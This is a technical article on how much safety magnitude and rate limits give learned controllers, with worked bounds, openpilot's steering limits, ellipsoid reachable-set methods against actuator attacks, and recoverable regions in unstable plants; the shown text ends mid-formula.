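# How much safety output limits and rate limits provide for learned controllers

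## Feedback loops, clamps and rate limits

A learned controller is a program that decides many times a second what a machine does next, using a rule learned from data or simulated experience instead of one derived from an engineer's equations. Learned controllers steer cars and move robot arms, and researchers have flown aircraft with them. Nobody can inspect a trained neural network and list everything it might output, so engineers often place two simple limits between the network and the machine. One caps the size of each output, and the other caps how fast the output may change. Both take only a few lines of code and apply regardless of what the network computes. It is less clear how much safety they provide, because in a car, for example, they limit only the numbers sent to the steering motor, while injuries depend on where the car ends up.

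### A car kept in its lane

The company comma.ai publishes openpilot, open-source software that steers a car along its lane and adjusts its speed while a human driver supervises. A neural network turns the last two seconds of footage of the road ahead into steering and acceleration commands. The car's movement changes what the cameras film, and the new footage goes back into the network, forming a feedback loop. The release post *openpilot 0.11* describes how the company trained the 2026 version of the network entirely inside a simulator, itself a neural network that generates driving video.

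Control engineers call the system under control the plant, which in this loop is the car. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next. A crude list of these works fairly well for a car. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study of learned driving in simulation, uses two coordinates of position, the heading, the speed and the angle of the front wheels. The controller is whatever computes the plant's input from observations, and a policy is a learned rule that does this. Observations differ from the state. A camera image, for example, contains evidence about where the car is in its lane, but that evidence can be misleading.

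An output's effect depends on the state. In the model that Rothenhäusler and colleagues use, a car with wheelbase L and front-wheel angle δ, at a steady speed v, accelerates sideways at v²·tan(δ)/L. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, one degree of steering produces a gentle bend at 10 metres per second (about 0.65 m/s²) and a violent swerve at 30 metres per second (about 5.8 m/s²).

### What the limits do to a command

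A magnitude limit replaces any output beyond a cap by the cap. Engineers also call it a clamp or a saturation. For a single output u and a cap U,

sat(u) = min(max(u, −U), U).

A rate limit ties each output to the one before. If the controller acts every Δt seconds and R is the highest permitted rate of change, then

|u(k) − u(k−1)| ≤ R·Δt,

where u(k) is the output that reaches the plant at step k. When a new command lies too far from the last output, the limiter moves towards it as far as the rule allows.

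Suppose the controller outputs a steering torque, with positive values turning the car left. The torque is capped at 3 newton-metres. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and R is 20 newton-metres per second, so the torque can change by up to 2 newton-metres at each step.

| Step | Command | Clamp only | Rate limit only | Clamp, then rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
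| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The clamp's output at each step depends only on the command at that step and always has the same sign as the command. The rate limiter's output also depends on its previous output, so it can lag behind the command. At step 5, the command is a firm push to the right, but under the rate limit alone, the torque that reaches the wheels still points left.

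A rate limiter adds its own last output to the system's state. A policy without access to that output cannot predict what its next command will do. Rothenhäusler and colleagues encountered this problem in their driving simulator, where the permitted range at each step depends on the immediately preceding accelerations and steering rate. They gave their policies the last executed action and the edges of the permitted range as extra inputs. Many controllers also have internal memory, and error can build up there while a limit holds the output, which engineers call windup.

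When a controller has several outputs, clamping each one separately can change the direction of an action as well as its size. *FreeSpeed* (2026), a study of how to change the speed at which trained robot policies run, found this effect in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm's controller clips each component of an action to the range from −1 to 1 and converts the result into a movement of at most 5 centimetres or half a radian per component. An action of (2, 0.5) becomes (1, 0.5), so a movement that should have gone 14 degrees off the first axis goes 27 degrees off it. The clip hardly mattered at normal speed, but with a fixed doubling of speed, 59.7% of the actions exceeded the range, and *FreeSpeed* had to widen it to avoid the distortion.

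### Where a limit can sit

Hardware sets some limits. A steering rack has a mechanical stop and a motor has a maximum torque, and no software error can exceed them. But manufacturers size actuators for every driving task, including parking and emergencies, so the hardware limits are usually much looser than safety in ordinary driving requires. The comma.ai post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* points out that cars can overpower their drivers. The company therefore sends the car only messages that the carmaker designed for driver assistance, so the carmaker's own checks also apply.

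Other limits run in software outside the policy. In openpilot they sit on the panda, a small microcontroller between the computer that runs the neural network and the car's internal network. The panda passes control messages only after the driver has switched on cruise control, stops passing them when the driver brakes, and restricts how the steering and acceleration messages may be used. According to the same post, "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", and developers may change the model as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. This separation lets a company retrain its policy from scratch, as comma.ai did for version 0.11, without justifying the limits again. The checks are also easy to test. According to *openpilot 0.11*, each check compares a value with a threshold, so the tests need only try values around the boundary.

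A limit can also be built into the last layer of the policy. A common design computes an unbounded number z and outputs U·tanh(z), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. This caps the size of the output at U for every input and every setting of the network's weights, unless someone installs a network without that layer. The layer can also stall training, which adjusts the weights by following the slope of the output with respect to them. For z beyond about 4.1 in either direction, the slope of tanh falls below 0.001, and learning nearly stops. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports this problem in a learned flight controller. Large weight updates pushed the network into the flat part of the curve, and the vanishing slope kept it there. The controller continued to respond to small tracking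 errors with commands that were aggressive but within the cap.

### Clipping in PPO

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward. One of its most widely used algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization or PPO, contains a step that also goes by the name of clipping, and the shared word invites a mistake. PPO compares the policy under training with the version that collected the latest data. For an action a in state s it forms the ratio r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which measures how much more likely the action has become, and it maximises the average of

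min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A),

where A estimates how much better the action did than the policy's average. With ε = 0.2, a good action earns no further credit once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. This discourages large changes to the policy in a single round of training. It puts no bound on the action. Thirteen successive rounds at a factor of 1.2 multiply a probability by more than ten, and after training the clip no longer runs at all.

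Rodrigues (2026), in *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko–Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning*, uses PPO to train a controller that damps the vibrations of a simulated beam. PPO's clip, with ε = 0.2, restrains the policy updates, and a separate clamp keeps the action between −20 and 20. Rodrigues warns against confusing the two.

In the driving study, Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained all their policies with PPO and identical settings, varying only the available actions and the limits on them. The standard policies, which had PPO's clip but no such limits, went outside the range of even aggressive human driving on well over a quarter of their steps. Their jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, reached up to about 46 times the bound. A developer who reports only that a policy "was trained with clipping" has therefore given no information about the size of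 its outputs.

### Three kinds of plant

The possible effects of a bounded controller output depend on the plant. The textbook section *Self-regulating, Integrating, and Runaway Process Characteristics* classifies industrial processes by how they respond when the controller is disconnected and the plant's input is shifted by a fixed amount and held there.

Some plants settle by themselves. If an operator opens a valve in a water pipe a little further, the flow rises and settles at a new steady rate within seconds. Each valve position has its own steady rate.

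Other processes accumulate their input. When 450 gallons a minute run into a tank and a pump removes 380, the tank gains 70 gallons a minute for as long as the mismatch lasts. If it has room for 700 more gallons, it overflows in ten minutes, even though the valve never moved beyond its permitted opening. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Operability of Processes* (2006) shows for the same arrangement that a constant, bounded change in input makes the output grow without bound.

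In a runaway plant, the drift speeds up. A stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat can behave this way, because a hotter mixture reacts faster and produces more heat. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Exothermic Tank Reactor* (2006) shows how automatic control can stabilise such a reactor, which is unstable when left alone. The controller has to act strongly enough to counter the drift. comma.ai can assert that "doing nothing is always a safe option" for driver-assistance systems because an attentive driver is behind the wheel, but doing nothing is not safe in a runaway plant with nobody standing by.

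Small details can move a plant from one class to another. If the tank drains by gravity instead of through a pump, the rising level pushes water out faster until outflow matches inflow, and the level settles. That level may still be above the rim, so self-regulation does not guarantee safety. A car belongs with the plants that accumulate. A fixed steering angle changes the car's heading steadily, and the changing heading carries it sideways, so its distance from the lane centre at first grows with the square of time.

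### From bounded actions to safe states

A clamp or rate limit, if it works, bounds the controller's action, but that doesn't guarantee that the resulting state is safe. In the driving simulator, policies under the looser of two sets of comfort limits complied almost perfectly, with a worst overshoot of 0.26% for jerk. Yet about 1.7% of their cars collided, compared with about 0.5% for policies without limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues chose the limits for passenger comfort, so this isn't a fair test of limits designed for safety. It does show that policies can comply almost perfectly with action limits and still have more collisions than policies without them.

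Openpilot tries to close this gap by requiring that the car's trajectory not change too quickly for the driver to react. Its documentation page *Safety* states that under the steering limits, which follow two international standards, the car needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation. That figure describes the car's state and depends on assumptions about the car. Safety also depends on the driver stepping in. If the driver doesn't and the sideways acceleration stays constant, the car moves four metres in 1.8 seconds, more than the width of most lanes, even though every command was within the limits.

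A guarantee that output limits alone keep a plant out of dangerous states must hold for every sequence of outputs the limits permit, under stated assumptions about the plant. This includes sequences that no test has produced, and the guarantee cannot rely on how the policy usually behaves. It is a claim about the reachable set, which contains every state to which permitted outputs can drive the plant.

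Rodrigues proves a small result with exactly this form. Let E be the vibration energy of the beam, a_max the cap on the action, and ‖b‖ a number for how strongly the action pushes on the vibrations. The controller changes the energy only by pushing on a moving beam. The push is at most a_max·‖b‖ and the speed at most √(2E), so the energy cannot fall faster than a_max·‖b‖·√(2E). It follows that any controller under the clamp, learned or not, needs at least

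√2·(√E₀ − √(ρE₀)) / (a_max·‖b‖)

to bring the energy from E₀ down to a fraction ρ of it. Rodrigues reads this as a limit on how well any controller can perform. With the sign reversed, the same inequality limits the damage, since √E can rise by no more than a_max·‖b‖/√2 per second however bad the policy is.

The experiments in the same study support a much weaker kind of claim. On a beam model with one mode of vibration, the learned policy cut the accumulated energy by 86.6% compared with no control. With three modes, it did slightly worse than no control, 3.049 against 3.004. The clamp had no visible effect on either result, because the largest action measured for any controller was below 1 and the cap was 20. The inequality covers both models and any other policy trained on them, without further tests. But its proof assumes a fixed number of modes and no outside force, whereas a real beam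 has more modes than that and is sometimes struck or pushed.

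## What a limit on outputs proves

For simple plants, we can calculate the worst effect of any permitted sequence of outputs with a few lines of calculus. In the models below, x is how far the quantity that matters is from its normal value, such as the change in a tank's level or a car's distance from the lane centre. The plant starts at rest at x = 0, harm begins when x reaches a margin d, and the controller's output u stays between −U and U.

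### The worst case for each kind of plant

The simplest model of a plant that settles by itself is

dx/dt = −x/τ + u,

where the time constant τ is the time the plant takes to lose about 63% of a disturbance. The pull back towards zero grows with x, while the push cannot exceed U. The two balance at x = τU, so no permitted sequence can take x past that value, however long it runs.

A plant that accumulates its input has no such pull. With dx/dt = u, the worst a controller can do is hold u = U, which gives x = Ut. In a car, sideways acceleration accumulates into velocity and then into distance, so the worst case is Ut²/2. With a rate limit R, the output needs U/R seconds to climb from zero to the cap, and until then the car can move sideways by at most Rt³/6. In a runaway plant, dx/dt = ax + u, the deviation also grows in proportion to its own size, at the rate a, and full output gives x =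 (U/a)(e^(at) − 1).

| Plant | Largest x after time t | Shortest time to reach d |
|---|---|---|
| Settles with time constant τ | τU(1 − e^(−t/τ)) | never, if d ≥ τU |
| Accumulates once | Ut | d/U |
| Accumulates twice | Ut²/2 | √(2d/U) |
| Accumulates twice, rate limit still binding | Rt³/6 | ∛(6d/R) |
| Runs away at rate a | (U/a)(e^(at) − 1) | ln(1 + ad/U)/a |

Only the bound for the settling plant holds for all time. For the other plants, given any margin and any output cap above zero, some permitted sequence of outputs reaches the margin. The limits determine only the shortest time in which this can happen, called the time to harm.

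Tighter limits delay harm less than one might expect. Halving the output cap doubles the time to harm in a plant that accumulates its input once, but multiplies it by only 1.41 in a plant that accumulates it twice. In the second plant, halving a rate limit that is still binding multiplies the time by 1.26. In a runaway plant, where a deviation grows exponentially at rate a without control, halving the cap adds at most (ln 2)/a, the time the deviation takes to double on its own. If a reactor's temperature error doubles every minute without control, halving the cap adds at most one minute, whatever the margin.

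The worst case also depends on the starting state. If a car is already drifting sideways at speed v₀, the drift adds v₀t to its worst case. If a runaway plant starts from x₀, that adds x₀e^(at). Past x = U/a, the controller's capped output is too weak to bring the plant back.

### Peak gain

A plant that settles may swing back and forth on the way, and then a steady push is no longer the worst input. To find the worst one, let h(t) be the impulse response, the plant's output at time t after a brief unit kick at time zero. The output of a linear plant is the sum of its responses to all past inputs,

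y(t) = ∫ h(s)·u(t−s) ds,

so |y| can never exceed U·∫|h(s)|ds. This integral of the absolute impulse response is the peak gain. *Norms of Signals* and the chapter after it, from a 1991 control textbook by Boyd and Barratt, give the proof and show that the bound is tight. An input that sits at +U or −U, and switches so that every past push adds to the present output, comes as close to it as one likes. The peak gain is finite only if the plant is stable. It also equals the total rise and fall of the plant's response to a sudden constant input, which makes it easy to read off a measured curve.

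Consider an oscillator with a damping ratio of 0.02, such as a slender mast that sways for a long time after a gust. Under a steady input U it eventually rests at some static value. If the same input arrives suddenly, the mast first overshoots to 1.94 times that value. But an input that reverses at the end of every half-swing adds to the motion each time. Each half-swing keeps a fraction r = e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) of the one before, where ζ is the damping ratio. Here r is about 0.94, and the contributions add up to

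(1 + r)/(1 − r) ≈ 32

times the static value. The build-up is fast: eleven half-swings take the mast halfway there. A clamp that looks strict when an engineer compares it with the static response can thus be too loose by a factor of 32.

Sine-wave tests can miss inputs that a system amplifies. Boyd and Barratt describe a filter circuit that doesn't amplify sine waves at any frequency, but an input switched at the right times drives its output to about 1.47 times the input's peak.

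A rate limit helps with oscillators because the worst input has to jump from one cap to the other twice in every cycle. Scale the output so that its static value under a steady input U is U, and let s(t) be the response to a sudden unit input, which settles at 1. Integrating the formula for y by parts gives

|y| ≤ U + R·∫|s(t) − 1|dt.

For a mast that sways once a second with a damping ratio of 0.02, the integral is about 5.1 seconds. With U = 1 and R = 0.5 per second, the worst case falls from 32 to about 3.5. The controller can still use its whole range, but crossing that range takes four seconds, in which time the mast sways back and forth four times.

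*Norms of Signals* and its companion chapter similarly compare two control loops around the same plant. Both loops have about the same peak response to a sudden input. Under a magnitude limit alone, the worst-case peak of one loop is about three times that of the other. Under both a magnitude limit and a rate limit, the worst-case peaks are similar.

### A capped correction to a trusted controller

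Most plants that people want to control accumulate their inputs or run away on their own, so clamping a learned controller's whole output guarantees only a minimum time before harm. An engineer can get a permanent bound by limiting the learned policy to a correction w, with |w| ≤ W, added to a trusted conventional controller that keeps the plant stable. The plant and the trusted controller form a stable system with w as its input, so the correction can shift the output by at most W times that system's peak gain, however long the policy runs.

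Suppose a trusted lane keeper makes a car's sideways offset y obey

d²y/dt² = −2·dy/dt − y + w,

in metres and seconds, so that the car returns to the lane centre in a few seconds without overshooting. The peak gain is 1. A policy that may add up to 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration can then never push the car more than half a metre off its path. Without the trusted controller, the same 0.5 m/s² moves the car one metre in two seconds and four metres in four.

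The bound holds even if the correction responds to the car's position, which creates a second feedback loop that can ordinarily destabilise the first. The small-gain theorem, which Boyd and Barratt also prove, rules out instability if the gains around the loop multiply to less than one, but it is hard to establish a gain for a large neural network. With the cap, the bound doesn't depend on the network's gain, because it covers every signal w within the cap, whatever produces it. The policy may still make the car weave inside the half-metre.

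The bound depends on the trusted controller having correct measurements of its own and enough room to act within the actuator's hardware limits. If one clamp applies to the sum of the two outputs, the policy can use up the range that the trusted controller needs, and the bound no longer holds. A badly damped trusted loop also has a large peak gain, so the permitted correction is smaller.

### One metre in a lane

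Openpilot's steering limits come from ISO 11270, a standard for lane keeping assistance (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014). It applies to systems that work at highway speeds, at least between 20 and 30 metres per second. The standard requires that the sideways acceleration caused by the system not exceed 3 m/s², and recommends that the jerk, averaged over half a second, stay within 5 m/s³.

With the acceleration limit alone, a car that starts straight and centred can be one metre off centre after √(2·1/3) = 0.82 seconds. If the jerk also stays within 5 m/s³ at every instant, the acceleration takes at least 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². By then the car has moved 0.18 metres and is travelling sideways at 0.9 metres per second. It can cover the remaining 0.82 metres in another half-second, for a total of 1.10 seconds. The averaged jerk limit is weaker because it allows the acceleration to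 jump instantly by 2.5 m/s² if it then stays constant for half a second.

| Limits in force | Time to move one metre sideways |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.82 s |
| 3 m/s², and 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second | 0.88 s |
| 3 m/s², and 5 m/s³ at every instant | 1.10 s |

comma.ai's figure in *Safety* is 0.9 seconds, which fits the averaged reading best. All these times assume a car that starts with no sideways motion. If it is already drifting at half a metre per second, even the strictest reading gives only about 0.88 seconds.

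The limits in the standard apply to the car's acceleration, while the controller commands the steering. In the car model with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, 3 m/s² corresponds to a front-wheel angle of 4.6 degrees at 10 m/s and 0.5 degrees at 30 m/s. A limiter that enforces the standard through the steering angle therefore needs the car's speed as an input.

For braking, ISO also limits the accumulated effect. A lane keeping action may not decelerate the car at more than 3 m/s², and if it decelerates the car at more than 1 m/s², it may not reduce the speed by more than 5 m/s in total. The operational limits do not cap how far the system may move the car sideways. The driver has to keep the car from moving too far, and the standard leaves responsibility for safe operation with the driver. ISO is preparing a replacement standard that excludes systems that steer continuously to relieve the driver,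 such as openpilot's lane centring.

### The time-to-harm test

Where the limits give only a time to harm, safety depends on somebody or something stepping in before it runs out:

time to harm > detection + reaction + recovery.

Detection is the time until a driver or monitor notices that something is wrong. Reaction is the time until the correction begins, and recovery is the time until the plant has stopped moving towards danger. People easily forget recovery. A car that has been accelerating sideways for a second keeps moving sideways after the driver turns the wheel.

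With a margin of one metre and both limits in force at every instant, the time to harm is 1.10 seconds. If the driver can cancel the fault and immediately produce 3 m/s² in the opposite direction, recovery takes 0.40 seconds, and the test leaves 0.70 seconds for detection and reaction. The test is conservative, because the car covers less ground during recovery than it would under a continued fault. Solving for the actual path gives the driver 0.86 seconds. Either deadline is demanding even for a driver who is watching the road with their hands near the wheel. After the 2.5 seconds that road designers commonly allow for a driver to react, the car in this model would be more than seven metres off course.

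The limits still help, because without them one degree of steering at 30 metres per second moves the car a metre sideways in 0.59 seconds. But only a very low cap would give a driver plenty of time. Lateral acceleration would have to be capped at 0.32 m/s² for the car to take at least 2.5 seconds to move a metre sideways. With that cap, a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a flat road could not follow a bend with a radius below about 2.8 kilometres.

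A tank that takes at least ten minutes to overflow passes the test easily if it has a level alarm and an operator who can shut the valve within five minutes.

### Enclosing the reachable set

Real plants have several states that affect one another, and simple formulas for the worst case soon stop working. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for linear plants with any number of states and inputs, developed with hackers in mind. An attacker who takes over a sensor, a network link or the controller can make the actuators do anything within their limits, so the engineer wants limits within which nothing the actuators do can cause harm.

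Computing the exact reachable set is intractable, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of states. The plant follows x(k+1) = F·x(k) + G·u(k), with m inputs that each stay within their own cap U_i. The method looks for a matrix P, which fixes the shape of the ellipsoid, such that the quantity V = xᵀPx satisfies

V(k+1) ≤ a·V(k) + (1 − a)·Σ u_i²/U_i²

for some number a between 0 and 1, whatever the state and inputs. Each term of the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most m. If V is no larger than m at one step, it is therefore no larger than m at the next. A plant that starts inside the ellipsoid V ≤ m stays inside it for ever. Standard optimisation software can search for the P that gives the smallest such ellipsoid, and the engineer repeats the search for different values of a. With one state and one input, the method gives back the bound τU for a settling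 plant.

If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, neither does the reachable set inside it. If the ellipsoid does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may be unable to reach them. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues also note that the reachable set is unbounded if the plant is unstable without control, so no ellipsoid can contain it.

They then reverse the calculation. The engineer describes the danger as a set of boundaries, such as a pressure rating or the rim of a tank, and the software searches for the largest caps whose ellipsoid stays clear of all of them. It looks for the largest because caps of zero would always pass. In a small example with two inputs, the original caps were 2.83 and 3.16. One danger boundary lowered them to 2.75 and 2.27, and a second to 1.33 and 0.87. For a version with equal caps, the researchers simulated 10,000 random runs of 1,000 steps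 each. The states reached nearly filled the ellipse, so in this case it was only slightly larger than necessary.

### Trucks in a platoon

The main example from Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues is a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together, here at 60 kilometres an hour with gaps of one metre. Each of three vehicles uses radar to keep its distance and adds a second acceleration command calculated from wireless messages. As with the capped correction, an untrusted command is added to a trusted loop, which here keeps the vehicles apart. The second command could originally reach about 1 m/s², and an attacker who falsified it made two vehicles collide in simulation. The method lowered the caps to about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.17 m/s², and the same attack no longer caused a crash, but the platoon took longer to reach its intended speed and spacing.

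The follow-up paper *DARIA* (Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, 2020) shows why testing a few obvious attacks is a poor substitute for a proof. In its simulation, four trucks drive two metres apart, and an attacker controls the second command of the first and last trucks. With caps of 4 m/s², the attacker can crash the middle two within two seconds by braking the first truck and accelerating the last. With caps of 2.3 m/s², this steady attack never causes a crash, but an optimisation program found a sequence that crashes the middle trucks within eight seconds. In that sequence the last truck accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, which sends a wave through the platoon. As with the worst input for the mast, the reversals are timed to the plant's own motion. With caps of 1.58 m/s², the ellipsoid no longer overlaps the dangerous states, which proves that no sequence causes a collision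 in the model. The true threshold is between 1.58 and 2.3 m/s².

The same study applies the method to four connected water tanks that drain by gravity and therefore settle. Of four attacks on the original pumps, random commands and a falsified sensor did little, a constant bias overflowed one tank, and an optimised sequence overflowed two. The first pump could originally go 8.6 volts below its normal setting or 3.4 volts above it, but the safe range was 1.48 volts either way.

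Such narrow ranges can interfere with normal work. Giraldo and colleagues warn that a plant under tight limits may respond too slowly for some uses. *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Actuation Limits on Cyber-Physical Systems* scored limits on a simulated ship's autopilot and found that very tight ones did badly on both performance and resistance to attacks, because the ship could no longer do what its operation required. *Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018) searches for caps whose reachable set avoids the dangerous states but still includes the states that operators need. Such caps may not exist, since an operator may need a state that lies beyond a dangerous one. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* replaces the fixed caps with a dynamic filter on the controller's output.

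In *Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing*, She, Wang and colleagues (2025) also choose which vehicles should accept the second command. In a platoon of three with gaps of two metres, using all three vehicles requires caps of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.34 m/s². With only two, the caps rise to 0.47 and 0.68 m/s². In a platoon of 20, the caps are between 0.12 and 0.16 m/s² with eight active vehicles, and between 0.08 and 0.10 m/s² with twelve.

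In all these cases the caps add up to between 1.1 and 1.15 m/s², so adding another channel leaves less for each of the rest. For the three-vehicle platoon, the total also scales with the gap, so the caps at one metre are half those at two. She and colleagues describe their strategy as restricting only the critical actuators, but their calculation also sets the second command of all other vehicles to zero. Capping the chosen vehicles and leaving the others free would therefore not provide the guarantee.

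### Why the proof covers any controller

These proofs do not depend on the policy, so they hold equally for a retrained network or an attacker in its place. A more capable controller can come closer to the worst case, as the optimised attack on the trucks did, but it cannot exceed it. Test results, however, may not hold for a different controller. The platoon with caps of 2.3 m/s² passed the test with a crude attacker and failed with a better one, although the trucks and the limits were the same.

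The proof depends entirely on assumptions about the plant. Giraldo and colleagues cite a 1999 speech by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who observed that people break systems with security proofs by violating the proofs' assumptions. For output limits, the largest assumption is the plant model. The ellipsoid method treats the plant as linear, which for most real plants is accurate only near a normal operating point. Wind, slopes and worn brakes also affect the plant, and the proof covers them only if the engineer includes them as additional bounded inputs. The plant must also start inside the ellipsoid, and a platoon that has just braked hard for an obstacle may be outside it.

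The calculation must also include every channel through which the controller can act. In the study of four trucks, the caps of 1.58 m/s² are safe against an attacker who controls two of the trucks. The proof does not cover an attacker who controls all four and so can act through more channels. Likewise, a limit on a car's steering does not establish safety for a policy that can also brake, because braking changes how the car responds to steering.

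Where the limit applies also matters. *Norms of Signals* and the ellipsoid method bound the input that reaches the plant, which may be quite different from the input the controller commands. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of control guarantees, says a certificate should state the magnitude and rate limits, how long the output may stay saturated, and whether the guarantee covers the commanded or the applied input.

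Finally, the limits have to stay in place. Giraldo and colleagues note that putting a limit in software instead of hardware gives attackers another target. Anyone can edit openpilot's limits because its code is open. *Safety* tells developers of modified versions not to weaken the checks on excessive actuation, and those who change the safety code must keep and pass the full test suite. comma.ai bans violators from its servers, but a ban doesn't restore the limits in a car already running the modified code.

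## How magnitude limits can prevent recovery

A cap on a controller's output limits its corrective actions as much as its harmful ones. In a plant that settles by itself, this only reduces performance. In an unstable plant, the drift grows with the deviation while the cap stays fixed, so beyond a certain deviation no permitted output can bring the plant back.

### The recoverable region

Take the runaway plant

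dx/dt = ax + bu, with |u| ≤ U,

where a is the rate at which a deviation grows on its own and b is how strongly the output acts on the plant. Both are positive. If x is greater than bU/a, the drift ax exceeds the strongest counter-push bU. The deviation then grows whatever the controller does, and the larger it gets, the faster it grows. At exactly bU/a, full output can hold the plant still but cannot bring it back. Recovery is possible only while

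|x| < bU/a.

This interval is the recoverable region. The argument makes no assumption about the controller, so better training cannot widen the region.

Recovery from near the edge is slow. With full output, the plant takes ln(1/(1 − a|x|/(bU)))/a seconds to return to zero. If deviations grow at a rate of a = 1 per second, recovery takes 0.7 seconds from halfway to the edge and 4.6 seconds from 99% of the way.

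For a runaway plant, a tight cap usually does more harm than good. Halving the cap halves the region from which the controller can recover the plant, but delays the worst a faulty controller can do by at most one doubling time (see the table of worst cases).

A constant disturbance w, such as a steady wind, adds to the drift:

dx/dt = ax + bu + w.

If the disturbance w pushes towards positive x, the edge on that side moves in to (bU − w)/a. The edge on the other side moves out by the same amount, because there the disturbance pushes x back towards zero. If the direction of the disturbance is unknown, recovery is dependable only for |x| < (bU − |w|)/a. A disturbance half as strong as the controller's full output therefore halves this region, and one as strong as the full output eliminates it.

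A rate limit shrinks the region further, because the plant keeps drifting while the output builds up. Let a = b = U = 1, so that the region without a rate limit is |x| < 1. Now let the output start at zero and change by at most R = 2 per second. It needs half a second to reach −1, and until then

dx/dt = x − 2t, so x(t) = (x₀ − 2)eᵗ + 2t + 2.

The plant recovers only if x is still below 1 when the output reaches its cap, so the starting value x₀ must be below 2 − 2e^(−0.5), or about 0.79. If the output is initially pushing x the wrong way, x₀ must be much smaller.

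| Rate limit | Largest recoverable x, output starts at 0 | Largest recoverable x, output starts at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 per second | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 per second | 0.43 | −0.51 |

The negative entry means that a plant exactly on target is already unrecoverable, because its controller is pushing the wrong way and cannot reverse in time. A monitor that checks x but not the limiter's last output would miss this.

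*Adaptive Dynamic Inversion Control of Linear Plants With Control Position Constraints* (Valasek, Akella and colleagues, 2012) describes a controller that uses the boundary as a safeguard, for plants with as many actuators as states. The controller continually computes the output each actuator needs to cancel the plant's own drift, and divides it by that actuator's cap. A ratio of 1 on any actuator marks the boundary. When the largest ratio comes close to 1, the controller stops following its commanded path and pushes the plant back towards the origin. Otherwise it sets aside the output that cancels the drift and clamps only the rest, scaling all components together to keep the intended direction of motion. The method needs a reasonable model of the plant, although it can correct the model's parameters as it runs.

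### Which plants can recover from every state

Engineers describe the free motion of a linear plant as a sum of modes, patterns of motion that each decay, persist or grow. An exponentially growing mode behaves like the runaway plant above, and any cap leaves some states from which there is no return. Without such a mode, the outlook is much better. Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour (2016), in *Global stabilization of linear systems with bounds on the feedback and its successive derivatives*, give the exact condition. Some feedback law with capped outputs can bring a linear plant to rest from every state if and only if

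- some feedback law could stabilise the plant without caps, and
- no mode grows exponentially.

The condition does not depend on the size of the cap. For example, a car drifting sideways does not drift faster the further it goes, so even a weak push eventually stops it. Laporte and colleagues also prove that the same condition is enough when the output's rate of change is capped too, however low that cap is.

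*A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls* (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1994) shows how to build controllers for all plants that meet the condition. One of its two constructions is a neural network with one hidden layer. It is therefore possible to prove that a plant controlled by a small network recovers from every state, but this proof relies on the paper's method for choosing the weights, so training a network of the same shape would not provide one.

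Recovery in this sense also does not mean that the plant stays safe on the way. If a car drifts sideways at 2 m/s and its controller can decelerate it by at most 0.5 m/s², the car travels four metres before the drift stops. This still counts as recovery under the theorem, even if the car was in the opposite lane at the time.

### Loss of effective gain

The theorem guarantees that some capped controller works, but not that a controller that works without a cap will still work when its output is clamped.

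A controller's gain is the ratio of its output to the error it responds to. Suppose the controller commands u = −kx. Once k|x| exceeds the limit U, the output stays at U however large the error gets, so the effective gain is U/|x|. In the runaway plant, the gain must exceed a/b to overcome the drift. The effective gain falls to a/b at |x| = bU/a, the edge of the recoverable region.

Many feedback loops become unstable when their gain is too high, and a clamp can help by lowering the gain during large swings. But a loop that also needs a minimum gain can fail if the clamp lowers the gain below that minimum.

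Such loops exist even where nothing grows exponentially. Suppose a policy sets the rate at which a car's front wheels turn. That rate accumulates into a steering angle, the angle into a change of heading, and the heading into a sideways offset, which makes a chain of three integrators, a plant that accumulates its input three times. In suitable units, and for small angles, the offset y obeys y''' = u. The law

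u = −(y + 3y′ + 3y″)

brings the car smoothly back to the lane centre. If something multiplies the gain by a factor N, the standard stability test gives the condition 9N² > N, so the loop is stable only when N is above 1/9.

If u is capped at U, the clamp cuts off most of each swing in an oscillation where the command goes far beyond the cap. The usual approximation treats the oscillation as a sine wave and gives an effective gain factor of about 4U/(πA), where A is the command's peak. This factor drops below 1/9 when the peak is more than about eleven times the cap. The oscillation then grows, which makes the command grow and reduces the effective gain further. The loop still behaves well when errors are small, so an engineer who tests only small errors will not see the problem.

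Other coefficients move the threshold but can't remove it. *Stabilisation of the complex double integrator by means of a saturated linear feedback* (2021) recounts that Fuller proved no clamped linear law brings a chain of three integrators to rest from every state, and that Sussmann and Yang proved the same for longer chains. For a chain of two, the same stability test gives no minimum gain, so a clamp can slow recovery but can't prevent it.

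Teel (1992), in *Global stabilization and restricted tracking for multiple integrators with bounded controls*, found a simple remedy, which is to put clamps inside clamps. For three integrators the law is

u = −σ₃(y₃ + σ₂(y₂ + σ₁(y₁))),

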